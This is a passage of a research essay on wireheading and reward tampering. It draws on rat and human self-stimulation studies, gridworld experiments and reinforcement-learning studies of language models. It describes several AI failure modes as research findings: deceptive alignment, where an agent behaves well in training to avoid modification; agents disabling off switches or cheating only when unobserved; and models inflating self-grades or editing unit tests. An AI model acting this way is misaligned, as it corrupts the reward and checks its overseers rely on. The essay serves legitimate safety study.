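The disagreement is over what the agent uses to rank its plans. Suppose a raspberry brings a reward of 1 and a blueberry 10, and the agent has met only raspberries. A planner that ranks plans by predicted reward picks the blueberry. A planner that ranks them by a learned value function, updated only by rewards actually received, may still value the blueberry at 0 and pick the raspberry. EfficientZero also uses a learned value function, but it updates that function with the results of its planning too, so a correctly predicted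 reward of 10 would soon raise the blueberry's value. Byrnes had in mind an agent that learns only from rewards it has received. He agreed that wireheading is an attractor, in that anyone who tries it will want to repeat it, but the agent judges the first trial with the value function it had beforehand. His argument therefore doesn't cover an agent that trains on imagined rewards, as Michael Cohen expects advanced agents to do.

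A different line of work predicts that the raspberry lover would take the blueberry *in order to* go on loving raspberries. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers neural networks that learn to search through plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing those that lead to some desired result. It gives the example of TreeQN, a Q-learning agent whose programmers built in a tree search for planning. A sufficiently flexible network might learn something like that search, so model-free training could produce a planner with its own goal.

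*Deceptive Alignment*, a companion piece on the same research, proposes that such a planner might work out what training rewards and learn that training will modify it if it scores poorly. It would then have a reason to score well, whatever its goals were. An agent that loved raspberries but was rewarded for blueberries would collect blueberries until training ended, then go back to raspberries.

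A reader asked how foresight could lead to two opposite conclusions, and Byrnes answered that the two arguments assume different kinds of training. He thought Hubinger and colleagues mostly had in mind model-free training that updates the agent at the end of each episode, which he compared to evolution. His own argument was about a model-based agent that learns continually, as a person does over a lifetime. Someone with a genetic liking for raspberries who wanted the world to eat more of them might do best to have many children, who would tend to share the liking. That person would also be wise to avoid highly addictive drugs.

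Another participant put this more generally. If selection acts on whole policies, a policy spreads by earning as much reward as it can in every episode. If training instead strengthens parts of a policy, the agent protects its values by earning reward for things it values and passing up reward for anything else, even if that lowers its total reward.

Suppose two policies both love raspberries, but one refuses the blueberry and gets a reward of 1 per episode, while the other takes it and gets 2. If each round of selection copies policies in proportion to their reward, there will be 1,024 copies of the second for every copy of the first after ten rounds, so refusing is a bad way to preserve a love of raspberries in this case. Suppose instead that there is a single agent whose odds of going for a blueberry start at 1 to 100 and rise by half each time it gets one. After 12 blueberries, it is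 more likely than not to go for the next, so it is safer for this agent to refuse the first.

The algorithms that engineers use don't fit neatly into either category. REINFORCE and PPO usually update one network, with no population of rivals, and delaying the update until the end of an episode doesn't turn this into selection among whole policies. The effect of the update depends on which thoughts led to the blueberry. It might strengthen "I should get blueberries", which would change the agent's goal, or "I should get blueberries now so that I can have raspberries later", which would preserve both the goal and the habit of strategic behaviour. The update formula doesn't guarantee either result.

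The participant who described the two kinds of selection also suggested an experiment, which they called hare-brained. Engineers could mix the two kinds of update and tell the agent which one applies to each episode. If the agent consistently earned more reward when selection acted on whole policies, that would show it could reason about its training.

The episode-based case is the awkward one for Turner's fourth premise. If tampering is the highest-scoring behaviour available in training, a planner that expects training to modify it unless it scores well has a reason to tamper. It still has a reason to avoid the anvil, because a policy that destroys itself early in an episode earns very little.

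### Why the button is not an anvil

Even if an agent judges death and wireheading equally bad, it cannot learn from a fatal mistake, whereas pressing a reward button once makes it more likely to press the button again.

Suppose the robot's judgement is nearly perfect, and it errs only once in every 1,000 passes by a ledge and once in every 1,000 passes by the button. It will fall off the ledge after about 1,000 passes on average, and the risk is the same on every pass. If each press of the button doubles the robot's odds of pressing again, the first press takes about 1,000 passes, the second about 500 more and the third about 250. After roughly 2,000 passes, the robot is as likely to press as not. The owner can gate off the ledge and expect the robot to carry on as before, but if the owner removes the button after several presses, the robot will still have learned to want it.

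An agent can learn some caution about fatal injuries from small ones, but it can't easily learn caution about wireheading from minor tampering, which brings a high reward. For that it has to rely on reasoning or on what others report.

Animals get part of their protection from death without foresight. In *The "Visual Cliff"*, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk (1960) put young animals on a board between a shallow drop and an apparently deep one covered with strong glass. Chicks less than a day old never hopped onto the deep side, though they hadn't learned about falling and could hardly have reasoned about it. Engineers can protect a robot similarly with a sensor that stops its wheels at an edge. Such a sensor would satisfy Turner's third premise, that workable agents restrict their exploration, but it wouldn't affect what the robot does with a cloth. Byrnes's argument works only for agents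 whose caution comes from general foresight.

Self-destruction is also easier for a manufacturer to notice than wireheading. A broken robot at the foot of the stairs is an obvious reason to change the design. But a robot that has covered its camera gets perfect scores, and a manufacturer who looked only at the scores might make more like it.

### What electrodes did to rats

The comparison with drugs rests on evidence from animals and people, which is better on what follows a first exposure than on how anyone avoids one. In the experiment reported in *Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation of Septal Area and Other Regions of Rat Brain* (1954), Olds and Milner put fine electrodes into the brains of 15 rats and placed each animal in a box with a lever that switched on a weak current. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the front of the brain, spent at least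 three quarters of their time pressing while the lever delivered current, and one pressed about 7,500 times in 12 hours. When the experimenters switched the current off, the same rats pressed for about a fifth of the time or less.

If a rat didn't press the lever regularly at first, the experimenters set it on the lever about every five minutes. The study therefore shows how strongly a direct reward can reinforce an action once an animal has experienced that reward, but it provides very little evidence about whether an animal would discover such an action for itself. The rats also had no chance to foresee the effect and refuse to press the lever.

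Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy's *Effects of the Availability of Rewarding Septal and Hypothalamic Stimulation on Bar Pressing for Food under Conditions of Deprivation* (1965) describes rats that could eat for only an hour a day. During that hour, one lever gave food and another stimulated the brain. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for stimulation so much that they starved, while rats with septal electrodes kept eating.

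The starving rats are a counterexample to the fourth premise, at least for animals without much foresight. Hunger normally protects a rat from starvation very well, but it didn't stop these rats from pressing the lever, and wireheading killed them. The short feeding time contributed a great deal to their deaths, though. When Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer (1964), in *Continuous Opportunity for Reinforcing Brain Stimulation*, gave rats food and stimulation around the clock for weeks, the animals pressed at a high rate but ate enough to maintain their weight.

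### Rats with something better to do

Access to a drug can be just as deadly. In *Toxicity Associated with Long-term Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine Self-administration in the Rat* (1985), Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise let rats inject themselves with cocaine or heroin without limit for 30 days. Ninety per cent of the rats on cocaine died, as did 36 per cent of those on heroin. The rats had food and water but little else to occupy them.

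Most rats turn down cocaine when they can choose an attractive alternative. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues offered rats two levers, one for an injection of cocaine and one for a drink of water sweetened with saccharin. In each daily session, the rats sampled both, then chose one or the other in each of eight trials. Ninety-four per cent preferred the sweet water. The preference persisted at larger doses of cocaine and in rats whose cocaine use had steadily increased. In a later analysis from the same laboratory, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010), fewer than 15 per cent of even the heaviest users continued to choose cocaine.

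Company can draw rats away from drugs as well as sugar can. In *Volitional Social Interaction Prevents Drug Addiction in Rat Models*, Marco Venniro and colleagues (2018) let rats choose between a drug (methamphetamine or heroin) and opening a door to spend a minute with another rat. The rats overwhelmingly chose company, including those that had scored high on a test for addiction-like behaviour. The preference weakened if the door opened after a delay or if choosing company sometimes brought a shock.

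These results count against the idea that one taste of a powerful reward is enough to hook an animal permanently. They don't directly support Byrnes's argument, because the rats had already tried the drug when they turned it down. The rats may have just liked the alternative more, without foreseeing how the drug would change them.

The rats' choice also offers only limited reassurance about reward-maximising machines. Rats could prefer sweet water to cocaine because cocaine isn't the greatest reward they can get under those conditions. A robot that controls its own reward signal can set it to the maximum, so no other activity could give it more reward. The closest match for the rats would be a robot that got only 0.5 per step from pressing its button and 0.6 from tidying. That robot would go back to tidying the toys after trying the button.

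### People with electrodes

A few people have had switches that stimulated their own brains. *Septal Stimulation for the Initiation of Heterosexual Behavior in a Homosexual Male* (Charles Moan and Robert Heath, 1972) describes a young man known as B-19. The treatment was meant to change his sexual orientation, which no ethics committee would now approve. In each three-hour session with a portable stimulator, he pressed the button between 900 and 1,500 times, and he protested when the researchers disconnected it.

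*Compulsive Thalamic Self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to treat chronic pain. She came to use it all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She often tampered with the device to make the stimulation stronger. At times she begged her family to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the device back.

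She is the closest human case to a wireheading agent with foresight. She predicted what the stimulator would do to her and took steps to prevent it, but by then she had already been exposed to it and had to resist the desire this had created. In Byrnes's argument, the agent decides while its original desires are still intact, which should make refusal much easier. Both reports describe single patients who were already ill, and doctors are more likely to publish dramatic cases than uneventful ones, so the reports show what can happen but not how often.

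Pleasure may not have driven either patient. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that such electrodes may produce intense wanting without much liking. If so, an agent could become attached to its reward without enjoying it or judging it worthwhile.

### How many people become dependent

Surveys show how often people who try a drug become dependent on it. In *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (1994), James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler used interviews with about 8,000 Americans aged 15 to 54 to calculate what share of the people who had ever used each drug had at some time been dependent on it. In *Probability and Predictors of Transition from First Use to Dependence on Nicotine, Alcohol, Cannabis, and Cocaine* (2011), Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a larger American survey to estimate users' lifetime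 chances of becoming dependent.

| Drug | Anthony and colleagues: users who had become dependent | Lopez-Quintero and colleagues: estimated lifetime chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tobacco | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, especially for tobacco, where the later survey left out people who had smoked fewer than 100 cigarettes. Both suggest that most people who try cocaine never become dependent on it. Dependence also takes time to develop. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues found that half of the people who became dependent on cocaine did so within about four years of first using it.

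A first use of cocaine is therefore less decisive than people who argue from cocaine to wireheading tend to assume. People who try a drug can still change course, and many do. Researchers disagree about how far this remains true after someone becomes addicted. *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) describes two camps. One treats addiction as a disease, citing addicts' extraordinarily self-destructive behaviour and signs that their brains work abnormally. The other holds that addicts make ordinary choices, based on beliefs and desires and still open to self-control. An agent has much more reason to avoid a first trial of wireheading if the disease view is right than if the choice view is, because on the choice view it might still reason its way back.

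American soldiers returning from Vietnam gave researchers an unusual chance to study how the same people behaved when their exposure to drugs changed. Lee Robins and colleagues interviewed men who returned in 1971. Nearly half had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, where both were cheap and easy to find, and about one in five had become addicted. As Robins recalled in *Vietnam Veterans' Rapid Recovery from Heroin Addiction* (1993), only about 5 per cent of the addicted men became addicted again in their first year home, and about 12 per cent within three years.

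Few of these men had used heroin before they went, but so many took it up so quickly that they had probably abstained more from lack of opportunity than from foresight. The same could be true of many people who have never tried cocaine. Those who do refuse it may be thinking of prison, overdose or the price, which an agent that maximised its own reward would consider too. Refusing for those reasons isn't evidence that people protect their present goals, which Byrnes's argument depends on. His own reason for avoiding cigarettes is evidence of this, but surveys of drug users can't show how common that reason is, because they calculate the rate of dependence only among people who have tried the drug.

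People who refuse an addictive drug out of foresight usually know what it did to others. Sigmund Freud had no such warnings when he began taking cocaine in 1884. He recommended it as a treatment for morphine addiction and gave it to his friend Ernst von Fleischl-Marxow, who became dependent on cocaine as well. Freud could think ahead, but he couldn't have predicted this effect from what doctors then knew. An agent that encounters an unfamiliar way to raise its own reward could be in the same position. In that case, careful reasoning about its goals wouldn't help it predict the effect until it or another agent had tried the method.

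## Experiments in which small agents can tamper with their reward

A small simulated agent can try tampering thousands of times without lasting harm. Researchers have given such agents an easy way to tamper with their reward, or something close to it, and watched what they learned. Most of these agents learn without a model and can't foresee the results of tampering. The experiments therefore show what may happen once exploration has led a learner to tamper, a situation that Turner expects real agents to avoid.

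### An agent that can reset its own needs

In the single-author preprint *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used PPO to train agents on two puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid. It gets a reward of up to 1 for solving a puzzle, and the reward is higher for faster solutions.

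An untrained agent rarely solves either puzzle, so Metoyer added a second reward for satisfying three needs: seeing new views, grasping objects and opening doors. Each need is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows by a small amount g at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up the key or opening the door lowers the matching need to zero. The agent's overall level of need, called its drive, is

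D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

and the second reward is the amount by which the drive falls at each step:

rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Picking up the key straight away would remove one of the three terms and give a reward of about 0.25. When the needs grow, the drive rises and the reward is negative.

In some runs, Metoyer let the agent reset all three needs to zero with an action that otherwise does nothing. Taking this action on the first step gives a reward of 0.75. This is wireheading because it changes the numbers used to calculate the reward.

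Metoyer counted a run as a success if the agent solved at least 90 per cent of its recent episodes towards the end of training. In DoorKey, 71 of 80 runs succeeded without the reset key and 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, all 20 runs succeeded without it and none of 20 with it. In one version of the DoorKey experiment, agents that learned from the puzzle reward alone succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20, but adding the reset key as well cut it to 1.

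### Why solving the puzzle still paid more

An agent that ignores the puzzle can't earn more than 0.75, however often it presses the key. Without discounting, its rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_(T−1) − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

where T is the length of the episode. The drive can't fall below zero, so the total is at most D₀, or 0.75. A second press earns only what the agent has lost since the first one, as its needs grew back. With a discount factor γ, the total becomes

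D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1)D_T

Both of the terms after D₀ can only lower the total, so the cap still holds.

Metoyer then checked whether solving the puzzle could earn more than the cap. For 200 layouts of each puzzle, Metoyer used a computer search to find the shortest solution and added up its rewards. A typical DoorKey solution takes 17 steps. If the agent presses the key once and then follows this route, it earns about 0.82 for the puzzle at γ = 0.99 and nearly 0.75 from the press, for a total of about 1.57. Wherever agents had a reset key, the best solution found for each layout included one or two presses of it and returned at least 1.46.

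An optimal agent would therefore tamper and still do its task, but it would gain very little by tampering. Metoyer calculated that, on a smaller grid, tampering added 0.012 to the best honest return when the needs grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew faster. Metoyer made this calculation after the experiments had finished, and it assumes an agent that can see the whole grid. Africa and Ting's proof that tampering beats honest work doesn't apply here, because it assumes that tampering yields the maximum reward every time.

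### Almost random behaviour

The agents with a reset key neither found this optimum nor fixated on the key. They chose among the seven actions almost at random. Entropy, a measure of randomness, has a maximum of 1.95 for seven actions, and the median in each version of the DoorKey experiment was between 1.84 and 1.94. A purely random agent would press the key on 14 per cent of steps. These agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when the needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27 per cent when the needs grew faster.

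This was often enough to keep their needs low. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the 0.75 available from their needs, but less than half of what the best solutions earned in total. They opened the door in only about one episode in six. Metoyer therefore cautions against saying that PPO learned to tamper. It is safer to say that PPO failed to learn the puzzle while the agents kept pressing the key.

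Half of the DoorKey runs reached the goal within about 27,000 of their two million training steps, and all but one reached it eventually, so the failures weren't just a matter of never finding it. Only 7 of the 77 runs that reached the goal and later failed had begun to solve the puzzle regularly. Metoyer suggests that an agent acting at random already gets most of the reward available from its needs, and that the frequent rewards for pressing drown out the rare reward for the goal. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

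These learners tampered with their reward and failed to reach the optimum. They tried single actions freely but seldom completed the whole sequence of key, door and goal. Weak exploration can keep an agent from discovering tampering, which is the only effect Turner's argument relies on, but it can also leave an agent stuck in a tampering failure that a better policy would have avoided.

It isn't certain that better exploration would have freed these agents, because Metoyer tried only one setting for how strongly PPO encourages randomness. A test on a related failure also counts against a simple explanation. Some DoorKey agents without a reset key kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which satisfied one need while the others grew. Metoyer predicted that this would happen less often if agents started near the goal early in training, but 10 of 20 such agents did it, compared with 9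 of 20 that started in the usual place.

### A price on each press

Metoyer also charged the agents for each press in the version of DoorKey with slow-growing needs.

| Cost per press | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 |

A penalty of 0.1 per press is small beside the 0.75 that the first press can earn. But at this growth rate, if nothing else relieves its needs, an agent has to wait about 30 steps after a press before another one earns enough to offset the penalty. Frequent pressing therefore loses reward, and agents that stop doing it have to find reward elsewhere. The penalty discouraged tampering without any threat of destruction. Seven of the 20 agents still pressed at least once per episode on average, but all 20 learned the puzzle.

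The result surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that only about 3 of the 20 runs would succeed at a cost of 0.1. That prediction was one of nine, out of 23, that the data didn't support. Metoyer wrote down the predictions before each round of training, but no outside service recorded the dates, so readers have to take them on trust. The drop from 71 successes to 2 is too large to be due to chance, but it comes from two small puzzles and one configuration of one algorithm, and nobody else has yet reported replicating it.

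### The noisy television

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an older experiment in which agents could control a source of reward that never ran out. The agents were rewarded for seeing things they couldn't predict. In the basic form of this reward, an agent that assigns probability p to what it sees next receives −log p. A new room gives a large reward until the agent has learned to predict it, and almost none after that. But a television that picks one of 30 channels at random gives an average reward of log 30, or about 3.4, per change indefinitely, even if the agent predicts as well as possible.

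Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. Reaching a goal in the farthest room brought an extra reward of 1. Without the television, curious agents typically learned to reach the goal every time. With it, they learned far more slowly, although some reached the goal consistently after enough training. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the same agent as switching channels forever instead of moving, which overstates the original result.

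*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) moved the television to MiniGrid, the software that Metoyer later used. The action that Metoyer later made the reset key filled about half of the agent's view with random symbols. Agents with the usual curiosity reward visited far fewer places when they had this action. Agents whose reward left out the kind of unpredictability that no learning can remove were almost unaffected. Improving the reward therefore largely fixed the problem without requiring the agents to explore less.

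Watching television is closer to specification gaming than to wireheading, because the pictures are unpredictable and the reward process works as designed. But the study by Burda and colleagues also bears on Turner's fourth premise, that one safeguard prevents both death and wireheading. In video games, their curious agents learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. The same reward also made the television attractive. Death in these games was only a restart, though, and an agent that can't restart couldn't learn to avoid death by experiencing it.

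### A drug in the game of Snake

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for something like addiction in Q-learning agents that played the video game Snake. Each seed the snake eats brings a reward of 20 and makes it one cell longer. A longer snake is more likely to run into itself, which ends the game. The researchers added a "drug" that, in one version, brought six times as much reward as a seed but made the snake eight cells longer. Eating the drug would therefore give the agent more reward immediately but make the game likely to end sooner.

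Agents trained with a rewarding drug scored lower than agents for which the drug did nothing. The agents with the rewarding drug ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference wasn't significant. The researchers suggest that these agents had settled into eating a mediocre mixture of the two, and that more exploration could get them out of it.

This is weak evidence of addiction. The paper derives a condition that would be enough to produce it,

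(k − 1)/γ > n² − L

where k is the drug's reward as a multiple of a seed's, n is the width of the grid and L is the snake's starting length. With the paper's values of γ = 0.9, n = 8 and L = 4, k would have to be more than 55. The highest value the researchers tried was 6, although they describe it as meeting the condition.

*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports a much clearer effect in a three-dimensional world. Its measure of drug-seeking rose from 0 to 0.63, 0.78 and 0.74 at three increasing doses, while the amount the agents moved barely changed. Agents trained on a strong enough drug signal evidently seek the drug, but this is weak evidence about whether they would find one that nobody had placed where they would encounter it.

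### Gridworlds and narrow exploration

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) collected several temptations and hazards of this kind into a standard set of tests. The tests scored agents on both the reward they received and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Neither of the two learning agents tried, A2C and Rainbow, passed satisfactorily.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the tests into text so that language models could take them. In one, the agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make them all look watered. Without training on the test, GPT-5-mini received an average reward of 13.3 but scored only 3.4 on the hidden measure, which suggests that it used the bucket. Nobody had told the models the aim of the test, so the gap isn't evidence that GPT-5-mini preferred reward to watering tomatoes.

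The researchers then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using a method that compares each attempt with others at the same task. In the boat race, the agent is meant to drive round a track, and it earns reward on tiles marked with arrows. The trained models moved back and forth over a single arrow. For the two larger models, reward levelled off at about 22, although driving laps could have earned about 50. The models never completed a lap in training, so the algorithm had no better behaviour to reinforce. This is clearer evidence than Metoyer's that narrow exploration can leave an agent stuck with a poor way of earning reward, although it involves specification gaming and not wireheading.

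Narrow exploration also led some models to destroy themselves. In another test, the agent must cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water because ending the episode early avoided further penalties, as in the earlier example of the pit. The 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal in one run, but other runs didn't repeat this. Restricting exploration, as Turner's third premise says workable agents must, therefore doesn't guarantee survival, at least in a simulator where drowning only restarts the episode.

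Encouraging the models to explore didn't solve the problem. In a related test with a forbidden shortcut, prompting the model to consider other routes only delayed it from settling on the shortcut. A small bonus for randomness had no effect on the failures, and one ten times larger made the models' output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models needed to commit to a different route for many steps, whereas the bonus only varied their choice of words. Similarly, Metoyer's agents acted almost at random and still didn't learn the puzzle.

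### Algorithms that ignore changes to their actions

Even a learner that explores thoroughly may not maximise reward. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen actions are sometimes replaced by others, because a supervisor has stepped in or the agent has damaged itself. They used two of the 2017 gridworlds. In one, the agent passes a bottle of whisky on its way to a goal. Drinking it brings a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's choice 90 per cent of the time (see the paper's appendix). In the other, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch.

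Agents trained with Q-learning drank the whisky but did not disable the off switch. Agents trained with evolution strategies, a method that tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest return, avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. SARSA agents behaved like the evolution strategies agents if their updates used the action actually carried out, and like the Q-learning agents if their updates used the action the policy would have chosen.

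Q-learning values each action as though the agent will be free to carry out its later choices. Langlois and Everitt proved that if a Q-learning agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, it converges to the policy that would be best if nothing ever altered its actions. So an agent can meet the exploration condition in Turner's first premise without learning the policy that earns the most reward. The same assumption that keeps Q-learning from disabling the off switch also leads it to drink the whisky.

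Langlois and Everitt also built a test with a supervisor. The agent chooses to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and in either setting it can do the task honestly or exploit a flaw. Doing the task honestly gives a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, the supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor stops the agent, which gets a reward of −3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose.

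| Algorithm | Chosen setting | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Q-learning, and SARSA with the policy's action | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but is stopped | −2.6 |
| SARSA with the actual action | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but is stopped | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Honest | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and worked honestly would earn an average of 1.8. Only evolution strategies did better, by behaving well in the simulation and cheating in reality. The other algorithms earned less, but their cheating was easy to see. Langlois and Everitt didn't test REINFORCE or PPO, the methods Turner had in mind, so the results don't show which of these policies those methods would learn.

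### One key press away

Metoyer's agents didn't have to work out how to tamper, because an agent acting at random would press the reset key about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode. The experiment can show how a learner responds to easy tampering and whether capping or penalizing tampering protects the task, but not how often an agent would find a form of tampering that takes many unlikely steps.

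A small change to the experiment would help to answer this. Researchers could make the agent press a particular sequence of keys to reset its needs, and vary the length of the sequence. An agent acting at random would have only about a 30 per cent chance of entering a given eight-key sequence even once in a training run of two million steps.

Agents that plan depend less on such accidents. Majha and colleagues put planning agents based on an approximation of AIXI in a grid where one tile permanently set their reward to the maximum. The agents had limited computing power and didn't always find the tile. Those that could plan far enough ahead consistently went to it, and how far they could plan mattered more than the tile's distance.

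Metoyer's puzzles also contain no fatal action, so they can't directly test whether one safeguard would prevent both death and wireheading. To test this, researchers could put a reset key and a deadly pit in the same grid and vary the number of steps to each. If Turner's fourth premise is right, changes to exploration that keep agents out of the pit should also keep them from the key, even when the key is much closer.

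## Language models trained by reinforcement

Metoyer's agents learned nothing about the reset key until they pressed it. Developers of language models, by contrast, first train them to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and only then reward them for solving tasks. By then a model has read about reinforcement learning, graders, software tests and programs that cheated on them. If such a model controlled the tidying robot, it could write "cover the camera" in its first plan, before receiving any reward.

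A model is far more likely to try something it can think of. In the earlier reward button example, pressing became common much sooner when the initial chance of a press was higher. Pretraining could likewise make a model more likely to try any form of cheating that people have written about, so that the cheating becomes common much sooner.

### What a model has read about reward

In December 2025, on his website TurnTrout, Turner withdrew one of his arguments from 2022. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to begin early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent wouldn't know about reward so early. People, for example, come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But Turner hadn't fully understood that language models are already "literate" when reinforcement learning begins, so they can have thoughts about reward that the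 training then strengthens.

He gave two more reasons why he now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. Models learn from pretraining that smart AIs always seek reward, and a model that thinks it is a smart AI may do the same. He also thinks a developer could easily make a model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to. But he still predicts that reinforcement learning won't turn a model into a reward optimizer spontaneously.

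Pretraining also teaches a model about the dangers of falls, fires and poisons. This knowledge is more reliable at preventing self-destruction than at preventing reward tampering, as with the robot whose goals were both reward and a clear floor.

Death does little to deter a model in this kind of training because, as in a simulator that restarts, the model gets another attempt. If it deletes the files it needs for a coding task, it usually just fails that attempt, and the next one starts with a fresh copy of the files.

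### From flattery to reward tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied whether a language model that had learned easy forms of gaming would go on to tamper with its reward. They trained the company's model, Claude, in steps that led to an opportunity to rewrite its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He took this as support for his view, since Claude almost never rewrote the function even though it was clearly broken.

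The result suggests that Claude had no strong preference for tampering, which supports Turner's claim about what models want. It gives weaker support to his claim that they won't explore tampering. That claim requires tampering to be so rare that training never gets to reinforce it, but the observed rate was 8 in 33,000. At that rate, a model would tamper about 24 times in 100,000 attempts, and if each of those brought a high reward, training would have plenty of examples to reinforce.

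### Models that grade their own answers

Tampering was much easier to find in an experiment by Africa and Ting. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model answered and received a reward based on the true quality of its answer.
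- In the "honest" condition, it also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, its own grade, between 0 and 1, was the reward.

Each run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, one of the two algorithms named in Turner's 2022 essay. The algorithm compared each reward with a running average of earlier rewards. If a model's grades had averaged 0.8, a grade of 1 was 0.2 above average, so the update made that grade more likely, however bad the summary was.

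On summaries, Llama's self-graded reward rose to about 0.95, while its measured accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Accuracy in the control condition was about 0.20. Models overrated their summaries by about 0.92 on average when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 in the honest condition. Control over the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation, and the rest was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward.

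Inflating the grade is wireheading by Africa and Ting's definition, so the experiment shows that a model-free method can readily teach wireheading when a model has to assign its own reward on every attempt. The models hardly had to explore to find this behavior, since they often gave themselves high grades before training had rewarded them for it.

The experiment is weaker evidence of what the models preferred. A model could write an excellent summary and still give itself a 1, so it never had to choose between reward and the task. In the selfgrade condition, reward did not depend on the quality of the summary, so training did not push the models to improve it. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, much as the best solutions to Metoyer's puzzles combined pressing the reset key with legitimate work.

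### Cheating on coding tasks

A model with access to a computer can sometimes interfere with the software tests it is rewarded for passing, even though developers don't normally let it set its own reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments from the company's production system. One of the cheats makes a program's answer count as equal to anything a test compares it with. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also got worse in situations unlike those it had trained in.

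The researchers chose which tricks the model knew about, so the study doesn't measure how often a model would think of them unprompted. It does show how a model can learn about a trick from text instead of first finding it by accident, as a small agent must. The model can then try the trick on its first coding task, and from then on reinforcement works as it did for the robot with the button.

The study also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the cheat is acceptable. According to Højmark and colleagues, this can partly prevent the wider misbehaviour but can still have undesirable effects. The same cheat can earn the same reward with or without the instruction, yet the model learns different things from it. This supports Turner's account of reward in one respect, since it shows that reward alone doesn't determine the goals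 a model develops.

Redwood Research trained two larger open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where unit tests determined the reward. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. This is wireheading by the definition used for the tidying robot, because the models changed the tests that produced their reward. A language model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore learn to tamper with its reward if it has the means. People often miss this because they class such behaviour with milder forms of cheating.

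### A rule against cheating

Steven Byrnes argued that an agent that cared about its task would foresee the effects of tampering and refuse to try it. A model that learned not to cheat before it was tempted to might behave this way. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested something similar with gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained it to follow a written constitution of five rules, including never to game an evaluation, and then rewarded it for cheating on coding tasks.

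The researchers measured cheating on programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Without the constitution, the training raised the rate of cheating on one set of problems from 3 to 38 per cent. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it during the same training. However, they cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike those in the training, such as writing a thank-you note that a grader scores by counting grateful phrases.

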